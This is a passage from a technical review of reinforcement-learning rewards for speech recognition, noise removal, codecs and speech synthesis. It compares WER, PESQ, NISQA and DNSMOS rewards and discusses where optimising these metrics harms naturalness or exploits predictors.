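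Rewarding low WER can also make a recogniser worse. Novosad tried minimum word-error training on a small recogniser that was already close to its best, and all four attempts raised WER, by 6.2 to 8.9 percentage points. On new recordings, the recogniser's candidate lists often contained a better transcript than the one it output, and always choosing the best of 16 candidates would have lowered WER from 6.02% to 4.44%. On the training recordings, the same selection would have lowered WER by only 0.007 points, because the recogniser already transcribed them almost perfectly. The reward therefore carried almost no information, and the updates followed noise. This may not be the only cause, since a second recogniser with about 100 times as much room for improvement also got slightly worse.

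This is why the choice of training recordings matters. An and colleagues chose recordings on which three other recognisers agreed with each other but not with Fun-ASR, and added long recordings and ones that had caused hallucinations. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar selection for a more recent recogniser.

### Choosing masks to help a recogniser

A separate recogniser has to supply the reward for a noise remover. *Reinforcement Learning Based Speech Enhancement for Robust Speech Recognition* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2018) used a Mandarin recogniser that stayed fixed throughout, as it would if another company had supplied it.

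Their noise remover chooses from 32 ready-made masks. An ideal binary mask keeps a frequency band when the speech in it is stronger than the noise and silences the band otherwise. Shen and colleagues computed these masks for training recordings, where they knew the speech and the noise separately, and grouped them into 32 typical patterns. A small network then picks one pattern for each 16-millisecond step, or for two steps at a time. The reward for an utterance compares the recogniser's CER before and after processing:

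R = tanh( 10 (CER before − CER after) )

An improvement of 5 percentage points earns 0.46, and no reward can exceed 1.

Shen and colleagues gave each utterance one reward, based on the recogniser's errors, and used the squared error from the clean recording to divide the credit among the mask choices. If recognition improved, the masks that brought the audio closest to the clean speech got most of the credit. If recognition got worse, training raised the score of the pattern nearest to the ideal mask, most strongly where the squared error was large.

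| Measure | Speech 5 dB above noise: untreated | One step per mask | Two steps per mask | Speech and noise equal (0 dB): untreated | One step per mask | Two steps per mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CER (%) | 56.14 | 55.60 | 49.18 | 81.40 | 77.20 | 65.75 |
| STOI | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| PESQ | 1.85 | 1.67 | 1.96 | 1.45 | 1.42 | 1.59 |

With two steps per mask, STOI and PESQ, which were not rewarded, improved along with CER. With one step per mask, CER improved slightly but PESQ fell. Unlike in Fakoor and colleagues' results, the fixed recogniser benefited from processing.

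The experiment is too small to support much more than that. The test set had 30 utterances, and the only noise was one recording of a crying baby, split between training and testing. The recogniser was also weak in noise. Its CER was 11.50% on clean speech, and even the best result at 5 decibels was over four times as high, so the noise remover had a lot of room to reduce errors.

It is also unclear how much the recognition reward contributed. Shen and colleagues first trained the network to predict ideal masks and then added the reinforcement learning stage, but they don't report the network's CER before that stage. The only other method they compared picked masks by finding the most similar training example, which made recognition worse than leaving the noise in.

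### A codec trained to preserve words

At very low bit rates, a codec has to discard most of the detail in a voice, and the usual training losses don't favour the details that distinguish words. *Optimising Neural Speech Codecs for 300 bps Communication Using Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents ClariCodec, a codec for links such as satellite and underwater channels, which may carry only a few hundred bits per second. ClariCodec sends 12.5 frames a second with 24 bits in each. Its encoder describes each frame with eight numbers and rounds each number to one of eight levels. A decoder turns these codes into a spectrogram, and a vocoder turns the spectrogram into sound.

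They first trained the whole codec to reproduce recordings accurately, then used reinforcement learning with group-relative advantages to train only the encoder. Ordinary rounding always gives the same codes for a given clip, so they made the rounding random, with nearer levels more likely. For each five-second clip, the encoder produced 16 different code sequences. A Parakeet recogniser transcribed the original clip and each decoded version, and the reward was minus the WER between the two transcripts. This method doesn't require human transcripts.

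Because the decoder and vocoder are frozen, the encoder can change which codes it sends but not the sound that a given sequence of codes produces. The decoder and vocoder learned to turn codes into natural speech, so the encoder has less freedom to produce artefacts than a noise remover that can output any waveform. It could still choose codes that change a speaker's voice or replace one sound with another.

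A second constraint, a spectrogram loss, keeps the output near the original recording by penalising the average absolute difference between their spectrograms. It replaces GRPO's usual KL penalty, which requires meaningful probabilities from the starting system. The first-stage codec could not provide these because it had learned only deterministic rounding.

| Test | WER before and after (%) | STOI | PESQ | UTMOS | Speaker similarity |
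|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear audiobook speech | 4.64 → 3.55 | 0.87 → 0.87 | 1.88 → 1.87 | 4.12 → 4.16 | 0.50 → 0.50 |
| Harder audiobook speech | 13.3 → 10.4 | 0.84 → 0.84 | 1.75 → 1.75 | 3.67 → 3.73 | 0.51 → 0.51 |
| A single speaker from another collection | 4.44 → 3.82 | 0.92 → 0.92 | 2.21 → 2.21 | 4.37 → 4.38 | 0.78 → 0.77 |

On the clear speech, the original recordings had a WER of 1.50%. Coding had added 3.14 percentage points, and reinforcement learning removed about a third of that increase. The other automatic measures barely changed. In a version for live calls, with a minimum delay of 374 milliseconds, WER fell from 6.63% to 4.53%, again with almost no change in PESQ or speaker similarity.

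Removing the spectrogram loss made surprisingly little difference, changing WER from 3.55% to 3.54% and PESQ from 1.87 to 1.83. The frozen decoder may therefore have done more to preserve quality, but this is only an inference, because Wang and colleagues don't report a run in which the decoder was also trained.

Listeners' MOS rose from 3.98 to 4.06. Five people rated each of 20 utterances, giving 100 ratings per system. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 0.9, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.13, so a rise of 0.08 could easily be due to chance. The result is still evidence against a large loss of quality. But the scores don't measure faithfulness to the original, since listeners gave another codec 4.52 and the untouched recordings only 4.19. Listeners also didn't transcribe the speech, so the test can't confirm that the words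 became easier to understand.

### Clearer speech, or a better fit to one recogniser

A policy could lower its WER by making speech clearer to everyone, or by producing pronunciations that one particular recogniser happens to get right. Wang and colleagues checked this by training the encoder with several reward recognisers. They used the same separate recogniser to compute the test WER every time:

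| Reward | Test WER (%) | PESQ | UTMOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 4.64 | 1.88 | 4.12 |
| WER from Parakeet | 3.55 | 1.87 | 4.16 |
| WER from wav2vec 2.0 | 3.59 | 1.89 | 4.15 |
| WER from the test recogniser itself | 3.52 | 1.88 | 4.16 |
| CER from Parakeet | 3.58 | 1.89 | 4.15 |
| Phoneme error rate from a phoneme recogniser | 3.51 | 1.79 | 4.20 |

Rewarding the encoder with the test recogniser lowered test WER by 1.12 points, while rewarding it with wav2vec 2.0, which has a different design, lowered it by 1.05. The gap should have been much larger if the encoder were mostly exploiting quirks of its reward recogniser, so this is good evidence that most of the improvement carries over between recognisers. The choice of reward can still affect other measures, as the phoneme reward gave the lowest WER and the highest UTMOS but the lowest PESQ.

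The improvement doesn't carry over so well in every setting. Yu and Kang (2026), in *Best-of-N TTS Evaluation is Confounded by ASR Family Alignment*, had a synthesiser read each of 1,127 sentences three times, used one recogniser to choose the best version, and scored the choice with others. They measured how much of the possible WER improvement each choice achieved, compared with always picking the version that the scoring recogniser transcribed best:

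| Recogniser that chose the audio | Scored by Whisper (%) | Scored by a larger wav2vec 2.0 (%) | Scored by HuBERT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distil-Whisper, large | 26.0 | 18.2 | 27.1 |
| Distil-Whisper, small | 0.0 | 6.8 | 22.6 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 7.9 | 26.1 | 27.1 |

Distil-Whisper is a compressed version of Whisper. Audio selected using the large Distil-Whisper scored far better than audio selected using wav2vec 2.0 when Whisper was the scorer. The order reversed with the larger wav2vec 2.0 as the scorer, and the two scored equally with HuBERT. The relationship between Distil-Whisper and Whisper doesn't fully explain this, since selecting with the small Distil-Whisper brought no gain when Whisper was the scorer. Yu and Kang also found that recognisers with similar internal representations didn't necessarily rank the choices in the same way.

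In this experiment, the recogniser only chose among finished clips, and the synthesiser's parameters did not change. Reinforcement learning repeats such choices over thousands of updates, so a preference that matters little in one selection could build up. ClariCodec's results suggest that no such build-up occurred in its training, perhaps because the frozen decoder left the encoder few ways to exploit a recogniser. A noise remover or synthesiser with more freedom to change its output would need separate testing for this problem.

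Recognisers from different families can still share mistakes. In *Measuring the Verifier's Floor*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) ran a recogniser on human recordings of the same sentences they gave to speech synthesisers. On audiobook speech, it missed 1.5% of common words and 32.9% of very rare ones, which occur less than about once in three million words. On a second collection, with more names and numbers, it missed 66.7% of the very rare words. A standard test would count many of these errors against the synthesiser.

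They then checked each word with two more recognisers and counted a synthesis error only if all three missed the word in every synthetic version. Among very rare audiobook words that at least one recogniser had identified in the human recording, the apparent error rate fell from 10.1% to 3.4% for one synthesiser and from 13.4% to 4.7% for another. Part of the drop comes from giving each word more chances to be recognised. About half of the remaining errors may have been alternative spellings, such as "Bessie" for "Bessy", but nobody has yet listened to the clips to check.

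A reward that ignored the words a recogniser misses in human speech would leave out many of the words that most need improvement. Borodin and colleagues found that the other two recognisers detected synthesis errors in 4% to 6% of the missed words, compared with 0.2% to 0.3% of the rest. But if the reward includes these words, a correct pronunciation may receive no reward, while an incorrect one that produces the right spelling receives the full reward.

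ClariCodec's reward partly avoids this problem, because it compares the decoded speech with the recogniser's transcript of the original. If the recogniser makes the same mistake on a name in both, the encoder is not penalised. But the reward also gives the encoder no credit for preserving the name more clearly, and penalises it if the decoded version yields the correct spelling. Error rates computed this way are also too low. When de Oliveira and colleagues used a recogniser's transcript of clean speech in place of the true text, word accuracy rose by roughly 2 percentage points.

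Choosing a recogniser that agrees with people is harder than choosing an accurate one. In de Oliveira and colleagues' listening test, the average scores of Whisper and Parakeet for each type of audio had correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 with those of 20 human transcribers, while the older QuartzNet reached 0.74. But the recent recognisers also coped with noise much better than people did:

| Transcriber | Words correct in clean speech (%) | Words correct in noisy speech (%) |
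|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1 | 85.6 |
| Parakeet | 97.0 | 95.0 |
| QuartzNet | 94.6 | 58.2 |

Removing the noise perfectly would raise people's scores by 9.5 points but Parakeet's by only 2, so a reward from Parakeet would do little to train a noise remover to remove noise that troubles listeners. QuartzNet would provide a much stronger signal, but it would also have rewarded all five noise removers that made the speech harder for people to understand.

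## Rewarding transcription accuracy in speech synthesis

A speech synthesiser's input text is also the correct transcript of its output, so nobody has to label recordings. The synthesiser produces several spoken versions of each sentence, a recogniser transcribes them, and reinforcement learning, usually GRPO, favours the versions whose transcripts have the fewest errors.

This reward almost entirely ignores prosody (the pitch, timing and stress of speech) because the transcript contains only words. "You're leaving on Tuesday" can be a question, a complaint or a correction, depending on its pitch and which word the speaker stresses, but all three get the same reward if they are transcribed correctly. Prosody affects the reward only where it affects recognition, and there the reward may make the speech worse by favoring slow, even delivery, which is probably easier to transcribe than lively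 speech.

Synthesisers also have little left to gain on this measure. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (Xiang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lists results on Seed-TTS-Eval, a common test of voice cloning. The human recordings have a CER of 1.26% in Chinese and a WER of 2.14% in English. The paper's synthesiser scores 0.84% and 1.54%, and several competitors also score below the human recordings. Once a system's error rate is below the human figure, reducing it further is not evidence that the system sounds more like a person.

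### A call-centre voice that lost its intonation

Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, trained a synthesiser for Korean customer service. They took an open model that generates audio tokens, trained it on 36,000 hours of Korean speech, and fine-tuned it on 18 hours of one woman talking to customers. They then applied GRPO with a reward built from two quantities. One is the CER, c. The other is ℓ, the average −ln p per token, which is low when the recogniser finds the intended text likely. They convert each to a score between 0 and 1 and combine the scores in a weighted harmonic mean:

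U_c = 1 − tanh(τ_c c), U_ℓ = exp(−ℓ/τ_ℓ)

R = 1 / (0.6/U_c + 0.4/U_ℓ)

The constants τ_c and τ_ℓ set how quickly each score falls as the errors grow. Because R is a harmonic mean, one low score reduces it sharply. If U_c is 0.9 and U_ℓ is 0.1, R is 0.21, whereas an ordinary weighted average would be 0.58.

The test used 50 sentences from real calls. In each trial, a listener heard two anonymous clips and chose the one with more natural pitch and flow, or declared a tie. Shin and colleagues collected 596 votes from 27 people and converted them into Elo ratings, which were first used in chess. A lead of 400 points means winning about ten times as often as losing.

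| System | CER (%) | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.90 | 1150 |
| GRPO with the reward above | 2.20 | 754 |
| GRPO with speaker similarity added | 42.63 | 879 |
| Preference training, round 1 | 5.80 | 1097 |
| Preference training, round 2 | 3.60 | 1190 |
| Preference training, round 3 | 3.30 | 1064 |
| Supertone (commercial) | 2.98 | 1047 |
| ElevenLabs (commercial) | 4.74 | 955 |
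| GPT-4o-mini-tts (commercial) | 2.91 | 849 |

GRPO produced the lowest CER in the table but also the lowest rating. Its rating was 396 points below the starting model's, which implies that listeners would choose the starting model about 91% of the time. The synthetic voice's pitch range also narrowed, which fits the monotone that Shin and colleagues describe.

Shin and colleagues then added speaker similarity to the reward. A separate network turns each voice clip into a list of numbers that characterises the speaker, and the similarity between two clips is the cosine of the angle between their lists. Similarity rose, but CER jumped to 42.63%, and the voice often failed to stop after reading the sentence. They suspect partial reward hacking, but CER was still half of the reward by weight, so a policy that successfully maximised the reward should have avoided such output. Unstable training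 explains the result at least as well.

### Human preference pairs as a remedy

To reward prosody without a metric for it, Shin and colleagues turned to direct preference optimisation (DPO). People listen to two versions of a sentence and pick the better one, y⁺, over the worse one, y⁻. Training then minimises

−ln σ( β [ ln(π_θ(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − ln(π_θ(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)) ] )

where σ is the logistic function and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before the update. The loss falls when the preferred version gains probability relative to the rejected one, so DPO needs no separate reward model. Each of the three rounds used 200 new pairs, generated by the latest version of the model.

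Only the second round ended with a rating above the starting model's 1150. The paper describes the first round as raising the rating to 1097, but that is a rise only in comparison with GRPO. Shin and colleagues suggest that progress stopped after the second round because the two versions in each pair had become too similar to teach the model much, though this would explain a plateau better than a drop of 126 points.

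If the votes were spread evenly over the nine systems, each system took part in about 132 comparisons, which gives its rating a standard error of roughly 30 points and the difference between two ratings a standard error of 40 to 50. The true uncertainty is larger because the same 27 people and 50 sentences recur. The loss of 396 points under GRPO is far too big to be chance. The gain of 40 points in the second round could easily be chance, and it is also the best of three attempts. The fall in CER from 2.90% to 2.20% is uncertain too, because it amounts to about ten characters if the sentences averaged 30 characters.

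The experiment is therefore strong evidence that this reward damaged this voice, but weak evidence that preference pairs improved on the starting model. The pairs also did not repair a flattened voice, since preference training started from a model that had not been trained with GRPO. Shin and colleagues conclude that the reward is at fault, not the training algorithm, but they changed both at once. Using DPO on pairs ranked by CER, or GRPO with a reward for prosody, would have separated their effects.

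### The same trade-off in acted speech

Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss in a larger listening test, reported in *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability*. They trained a synthesiser to act scenes from Chinese television dramas, given a description of the scene and its characters. They also built a reward for style. A large speech model receives the text of a line, the synthetic reading of it and the text again, then estimates how probable the real actor's reading is as a continuation. The average log-probability per audio token, called MCLP, should be higher when the two readings share a style.

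The combined reward is

R = MCLP + 15 − 10 × CER if CER is at most 0.2, and R = 0 otherwise.

With a typical MCLP of −4.6, a clip with a CER of 0.19 earns 8.5 and one with a CER of 0.21 earns nothing. The threshold prevents the policy from trading intelligibility for style beyond that point. Forty-eight listeners then rated how well the voices fitted the scene and character, on a scale from 0.5 to 5:

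| Reward | CER (%) | Style rating |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.33 | 3.18 |
| CER only | 0.78 | 2.33 |
| MCLP only | 61.14 | 1.15 |
| Both, with the threshold | 1.13 | 3.58 |

Rewarding low CER alone removed three quarters of the errors but lowered the style score by 0.85 points, far more than the reported margin of error of about 0.05. Ren and colleagues describe the resulting speech as flatter and less expressive. Rewarding MCLP alone produced the highest MCLP but the lowest rating, because the policy learned to hack the reward by ending its lines with repetitive sounds that raised MCLP.

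With both rewards, CER and style improved together, so a transcription reward doesn't have to reduce expressiveness if another part of the reward encourages it. However, the experiment removed each reward completely, so it doesn't isolate the threshold's effect. MCLP also requires an actor's recording of every training sentence, which removes the main convenience of a transcription reward.

### Slower speech and rewards for duration

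A policy can also make its words easier to recognise by drawing them out. Gao and colleagues, who compared GRPO with the differentiable method DiffRO, mention that synthesisers tend to slow down under recognition rewards. They counter this with a second reward:

R = −|T − T_m| / T_m

where T is the length of a clip and T_m is the median length in its group. A clip 20% longer than the median loses 0.2. When they added this to the filtered combination of GRPO and DiffRO, WER fell slightly further, from 3.38% to 3.33% in Chinese and from 5.40% to 5.28% in English. They say that it stopped the slowing but give no speaking rates. Since the median moves with the policy, the reward resists each new slowdown but can't bring the voice back to its original pace.

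Gao and colleagues also tried to protect expressiveness by rewarding diversity, measured as the differences between the token sequences in a group plus the spread of the pitch. WER rose to 3.41% and 5.58%. They report that this version did best in subjective evaluation, but they publish no ratings. Listeners' ratings are the evidence most needed here, because the formula rewards erratic pitch as well as expressive pitch.

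Learned rewards can also cause slow speech. *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis* (2026) describes a reward model trained on experts' speech to older adults. The experts spoke slowly, and the policy exaggerated this with too many pauses and stretched words. The reward model scored the policy's speech as high as 3.67, compared with 2.67 for the real recordings, but older listeners gave the policy's speech some of the lowest ratings in the test.

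### Rewarding emphasis and pronunciation

Some recent work makes the reward more specific. Li, Silas and colleagues (2026), in *EmphTTS*, wanted a synthesiser that stresses the words a user marks. Their system first chooses the length of the whole utterance and then fills it with speech, and GRPO trains only the part that chooses the length. The reward is

R = −3 × WER + speaker similarity + balanced accuracy

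A network detects which words are stressed. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of words meant to be stressed that the network labels as stressed and the share of words meant to be unstressed that it labels as unstressed.

Emphasis also improved according to a second detector that wasn't used in training. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false stresses, rose from 0.67 to 0.75, while WER fell from 4.52% to 3.25%. Slowing down a version without the length predictor gave an F1 of 0.71, so slower speech alone doesn't explain the improvement. Listeners preferred the emphasis after GRPO in 43.7% of trials and the emphasis before it in 30.0%, with the rest ties. The split was 35.5% to 32.5% against the version without a length predictor at normal speed, a difference that could be due to chance. Ratings of how human the voice sounded did not improve. The experiments didn't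 include a GRPO run with only WER and speaker similarity as rewards, so some of the gain may not come from the emphasis reward.

Pronunciation might seem safe under a transcription reward, but Japanese shows otherwise. Many of its characters have several readings. The character for "life", for example, is "sei" in the word for student and "nama" in the word for draught beer. If a synthesiser picks the wrong reading, a recogniser may guess the word from context and write the correct character anyway, so the mistake goes unpunished. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pronunciation-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Japanese Text-to-Speech with Kana-Domain ASR Rewards*, therefore used a recogniser that writes kana, the Japanese phonetic script, and compared it with an ordinary one under otherwise identical GRPO training:

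| System | Reading errors (%) | Reading errors, separate recogniser (%) | Ordinary CER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.77 | 16.69 | 6.08 |
| Ordinary CER reward | 9.65 | 14.78 | 4.10 |
| Kana CER reward | 7.17 | 11.52 | 4.15 |

The kana reward cut reading errors by a quarter compared with the ordinary reward, with almost no increase in ordinary CER. The improvement held when measured with a recogniser not used in training, so the policy was not just exploiting quirks of one recogniser. Training with the kana reward also reached its best validation result after 4,000 steps, compared with 18,000 for the ordinary reward.

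Without a KL penalty, however, the kana reward more than doubled the output length within a few thousand steps. A penalty with a weight of 0.04 kept the average duration within 2% of the original. Automatic quality scores barely changed, but they were not designed to detect a loss of intonation, and Zhu and colleagues ran no listening test.

### Rewards in released systems

Companies now use transcription rewards in many of the synthesisers they release, usually alongside speaker similarity. *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025), from the company Inworld, adds DNSMOS as a third reward, with equal weights:

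R = exp(−2.5 × WER) + (similarity + 1)/2 + (DNSMOS − 1)/4

On English test sentences, the smaller of Inworld's two models had a WER of 7.9% after supervised training and 6.3% when finished. The larger went from 6.9% to 5.1%. Inworld also trained a separate model on each reward but plotted each one only on the metric it was trained on, so the plots don't show side effects on other metrics. About 20 listeners cast over 400 votes in a comparison with three commercial rivals. The larger model won 59% to 61% of the votes against each rival, but with only 28 to 46 votes per pairing, none of these results is clearly different from a tie. More importantly, the listeners never heard the models as they were before reinforcement learning, so the votes don't measure its effect.

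For ByteDance's long-dialogue generator, SwanVoice, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a stricter transcription reward that compares individual speech sounds and tones instead of words, and average the result with speaker similarity. They report that the voice also became more expressive "in qualitative inspection", the opposite of what happened to the Korean voice. But their main results cover only the finished system, and an AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored expressiveness. SwanVoice scored highest, with 3.81 out of 5 on single-speaker speech against 3.42 for the best competitor. Its content error rate was 17.2%, higher than the competitors' average of about 12%, even though the reward targeted pronunciation.

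*JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (2026) describes a reward of the same kind, negative WER plus speaker similarity, and adds difficult training texts with repeated words, phrases and clauses. Xiang and colleagues add the most to the transcription reward. In the first of two reinforcement learning stages, they also reward normal durations, varied output and plausible pauses. In the second, they combine speaker similarity, recognition accuracy and DNSMOS, dividing each by its standard deviation so that the most variable one doesn't dominate. They chose this mixture because more aggressive training on CER and WER "consistently comes at the expense of speech naturalness and expressiveness". This observation deserves some weight because they developed a leading system, but they give no figures for it.

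Their system ranked first on the Artificial Analysis speech arena, a public leaderboard, in July 2026. Its rating of 1,237 was statistically tied with the runner-up's. This shows that a system trained with these rewards can sound good, but it can't show that the rewards helped, because the competitors also differ in training data, model size and voices.

Audio8-TTS is the exception, since its developers tested each stage on listeners. In *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model*, GRPO with rewards for WER and speaker similarity lowered the average error rate across nine languages from 5.41% to 5.01%. Listeners in a blind test rated the model about the same before and after this stage. The developers then added a realism critic, a network that compares each clip with a human recording of the same sentence, trained on listeners' rankings of other synthesisers and on recordings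 with shortened pauses. The error rate fell again, to 4.86%, and the listeners' rating rose substantially, although the paper doesn't publish the ratings.

Because the critic favoured clips that kept their pauses, it could also have encouraged longer speech. The developers therefore penalised any clip more than 35% longer than the human recording. Unlike Gao's median, this limit can't drift with the policy. Average duration stayed within 6% of its initial value.

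In this case a transcription reward didn't benefit listeners but apparently did no harm, unlike in the Korean and role-play experiments. The difference may be due to how far each policy moved from its starting point. Ren and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.001, a fortieth of the weight that kept Zhu's voices at their normal length, and Shin and colleagues don't mention a KL penalty. The training method may matter too. *GROW* (2026) compares two ways of training the same synthesiser on WER and speaker similarity, with UTMOS as a held-out metric. On average, UTMOS fell under GRPO and rose under the paper's own method, which also reduced WER more, by 0.46 percentage points against 0.27. The paper attributes the drop in UTMOS to the random noise that GRPO adds to the sampling steps of this kind of synthesiser, so the reward isn't always the cause when quality drops after training on WER.

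## Rewarding predicted sound quality

Rewarding a quality metric is a more direct way to improve sound quality than rewarding low WER. Researchers first tried it on noise removal, with PESQ as the metric.

### PESQ and STOI as rewards

Koizumi and colleagues, whose 2018 noise remover tries out random masks during training, used both PESQ and STOI as rewards. They rescaled both metrics to run from 0 to 100, so that the same step size would suit either:

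PESQ reward = 20 × (PESQ + 0.5)

STOI reward = 100 × STOI

One network learned from the PESQ reward, one from the STOI reward and one from the average of the two. All three started as copies of a network that had learned to predict clean speech by maximum likelihood, which is closely related to minimising MSE.

The test set mixed 300 Japanese utterances with noise from airports, amusement parks, offices and parties. These are the results for speech 6 decibels stronger than the noise. SDR is the signal-to-distortion ratio, and higher is better:

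| Training | SDR (dB) | PESQ | STOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated recordings | 7.3 | 2.20 | 0.926 |
| No reinforcement learning | 13.7 | 2.65 | 0.915 |
| PESQ reward | 13.2 | 2.76 | 0.906 |
| STOI reward | 14.4 | 2.56 | 0.938 |
| Average of both rewards | 11.9 | 2.76 | 0.918 |

Each reward raised its own metric at all four noise levels, PESQ by about 0.1 and STOI by 0.013 to 0.056. The STOI reward lowered PESQ at every level. The PESQ reward lowered STOI at the two lower noise levels and raised it at the two higher ones. The rewards may have had these different effects because the masks learned with the PESQ reward suppressed noise strongly, even where this distorted the middle and high frequencies of the speech, while those learned with the STOI reward left some noise in the pauses and kept the speech more intact.

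The relationship between two measures can depend on how noisy the recordings are. As training raised STOI, the signal error (MSE) rose on the noisiest recordings (a correlation of 0.76) but fell on the cleanest (−0.98). Gains in PESQ had almost no correlation with MSE at any noise level.

Sixteen listeners then rated 20 clips from each system for speech distortion, background noise and overall quality. They rated the network trained with the PESQ reward above the starting network on all three, with statistically significant differences. In a separate test, 16 people wrote down unfamiliar Japanese words and got significantly more right with the network trained with the STOI reward than with the starting network. Each reward therefore improved what its metric was designed to predict.

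De Oliveira and colleagues found the opposite with PESQ. Their noise remover was also trained on PESQ, but its output sounded worse than the noisy original. The results may differ because Koizumi's network stayed closer to its starting point. It gained only 0.1 in PESQ, and its mask, with values between 0 and 1, could turn parts of a recording down but couldn't add new sounds. De Oliveira's model followed the gradient of PESQ itself to a score that looked state of the art.

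Koizumi and colleagues also retested their 2017 method, which picks from a set of ready-made masks, with 128 masks instead of 32. With the STOI reward, it did as well as the newer method. With the PESQ reward, it scored lower on PESQ than the network without reinforcement learning at three of the four noise levels. They attribute this to the limited variety of masks, so a policy may need fine control over its output to benefit from a PESQ reward.

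Averaging the two rewards raised PESQ as much as the PESQ reward alone and kept STOI above the starting network's in three of the four conditions. But SDR, which was not part of the reward, fell, most of all on the cleanest recordings. There it dropped from 17.9 decibels to 13.8, barely above the 13.3 of the untreated audio, while either reward alone gave at least 16.8. The listening tests did not include the network trained with the combined reward, so they can't show whether people would have heard the extra distortion.

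### A reward from NISQA

Unlike PESQ, NISQA does not need a clean recording for comparison. Kumar, Perrault and Williamson (2024) used it instead in *Using RLHF to align speech enhancement approaches to mean-opinion quality scores*. Nobody rated any audio during their reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), so the human feedback consists of the ratings from which NISQA had learned.

They started from two finished noise removers, MetricGAN+ and the stronger CMGAN. For each noisy recording, the reward is

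R = NISQA(new output) − NISQA(original system's output)

The second term acts as a baseline. Adding a little Gaussian noise to the masks made the policy stochastic. Training combined the policy gradient with the ordinary MSE loss and a KL penalty with a weight of 0.0001.

| Further training of CMGAN | PESQ | SI-SDR (dB) | NISQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.39 | 20.02 | 4.65 |
| MSE only | 3.41 | 20.14 | 4.66 |
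| MSE and PESQ reward | 3.44 | 20.23 | 4.72 |
| MSE and NISQA reward | 3.39 | 20.28 | 4.73 |
| MSE and both rewards | 3.43 | 20.25 | 4.71 |

The policy gradient did help, since the NISQA reward raised NISQA by 0.08, while MSE training alone raised it by only 0.01. The PESQ reward raised NISQA almost as much as the NISQA reward did, so the two metrics' gradients apparently pointed in similar directions near this starting point.

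Kumar and colleagues conclude that training needs both the policy gradient and the squared error. Their table supports only the need for the policy gradient, because every reinforcement learning run included the squared error. The combined reward scored between the two single rewards on PESQ and SI-SDR and slightly below both on NISQA, although they describe it as worse than either on all metrics. The gaps are 0.01 or 0.02, so a second run could easily change the order.

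The gains also appeared on recordings from a different collection, where NISQA rose from 4.12 to 4.17 for single speakers. For MetricGAN+, SI-SDR improved from 7.98 to 9.57 decibels and PESQ fell from 3.15 to 3.12. Kumar and colleagues ran no listening test, and people might not hear a gain of 0.08 on a five-point scale.

A later experiment shows what can happen with fewer restraints. Alavi and Williamson (2026), in *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?*, trained a small noise remover with GRPO on the same collection of recordings that Kumar and colleagues used. The reward came from a MOS predictor of their own, and they left out the KL penalty so that only the predictor would limit reward hacking. These are the average changes over three runs:

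| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Rewarded predictor | +0.26 |
| SI-SDR | −6.1 dB |
| ESTOI | −0.057 |
| PESQ | −0.23 |
| DNSMOS | −0.08 |
| NISQA | +0.34 |
| UTMOS | +0.02 |

The fall in PESQ varied widely between runs, but SI-SDR fell far more consistently. These results show that a MOS predictor can be a poor held-out metric for a system trained on another MOS predictor. Someone who checked this noise remover only with NISQA would have concluded that it had improved. The results don't prove that Kumar's squared-error term was necessary, because the noise remover and the predictor were different too.

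### DNSMOS alone and in combination

Wang and colleagues trained FlowSE-GRPO, a flow-matching model for removing noise, with DNSMOS as the only reward. The DNSMOS score rose from about 3.36 to 3.59 in roughly 1,500 updates. They call this increase implausible and take it as a sign of reward hacking.

Two other rewards, speaker similarity and SpeechBERTScore, each raised their own measure but lowered DNSMOS when used separately. SpeechBERTScore uses the internal features of a pretrained speech network to check whether the output has the same content as the clean recording.

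To fix this, they combined all three rewards. They divided each reward by its standard deviation and added the results, with a weight of 0.6 for DNSMOS and 1 for each of the others. They chose 0.6 after trying four weights, because larger weights let DNSMOS dominate training and smaller ones gave it too little influence.

| Measure | Before | As the only reward | With the combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
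| DNSMOS | 3.37 | 3.59 | 3.55 |
| Speaker similarity | 0.889 | 0.912 | 0.904 |
| SpeechBERTScore | 0.864 | 0.872 | 0.867 |

The combined reward improved all three measures, so DNSMOS can rise without making the voice or content less faithful. Wang and colleagues conclude that combining rewards alleviates reward hacking. But the combined reward still raised DNSMOS to 3.549, about three quarters of the gain they had found implausible when the score reached 3.59, so this result needs an explanation too.

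An independent measure could have settled this, but all the reported scores come from predictors used in the reward, including the separate scores for speech and background noise, which DNSMOS also produces. The paper reports no listening test. The runs also differ in more than the reward, since the DNSMOS-only run that reached 3.59 used less random exploration than the combined run, which lasted 5,000 updates.

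When rewards are added together, training can lower one of them whenever the others rise by more. The sum discourages an exploit only if some other reward falls when the exploit appears. Speaker similarity and SpeechBERTScore would probably fall if the noise remover changed the voice or the words, but they might not penalise an unpleasant artefact that leaves both recognisable.

### A listening test of five versions

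Berdoz and colleagues did ask listeners. They post-trained two noise removers that work like language models, UniSE and GenSE, with the reward

R = DNSMOS + (1 − WER) + UTMOS

Whisper supplied the transcripts for the WER. The metrics have equal weights, but DNSMOS and UTMOS each have a range of four points, while WER is usually between 0 and 1. One extra wrong word in ten lowers the reward by 0.1, and a rise of 0.2 in DNSMOS more than offsets this. If the two predictors vary more than WER among the four samples in a group, they mostly determine which sample gets the highest reward.

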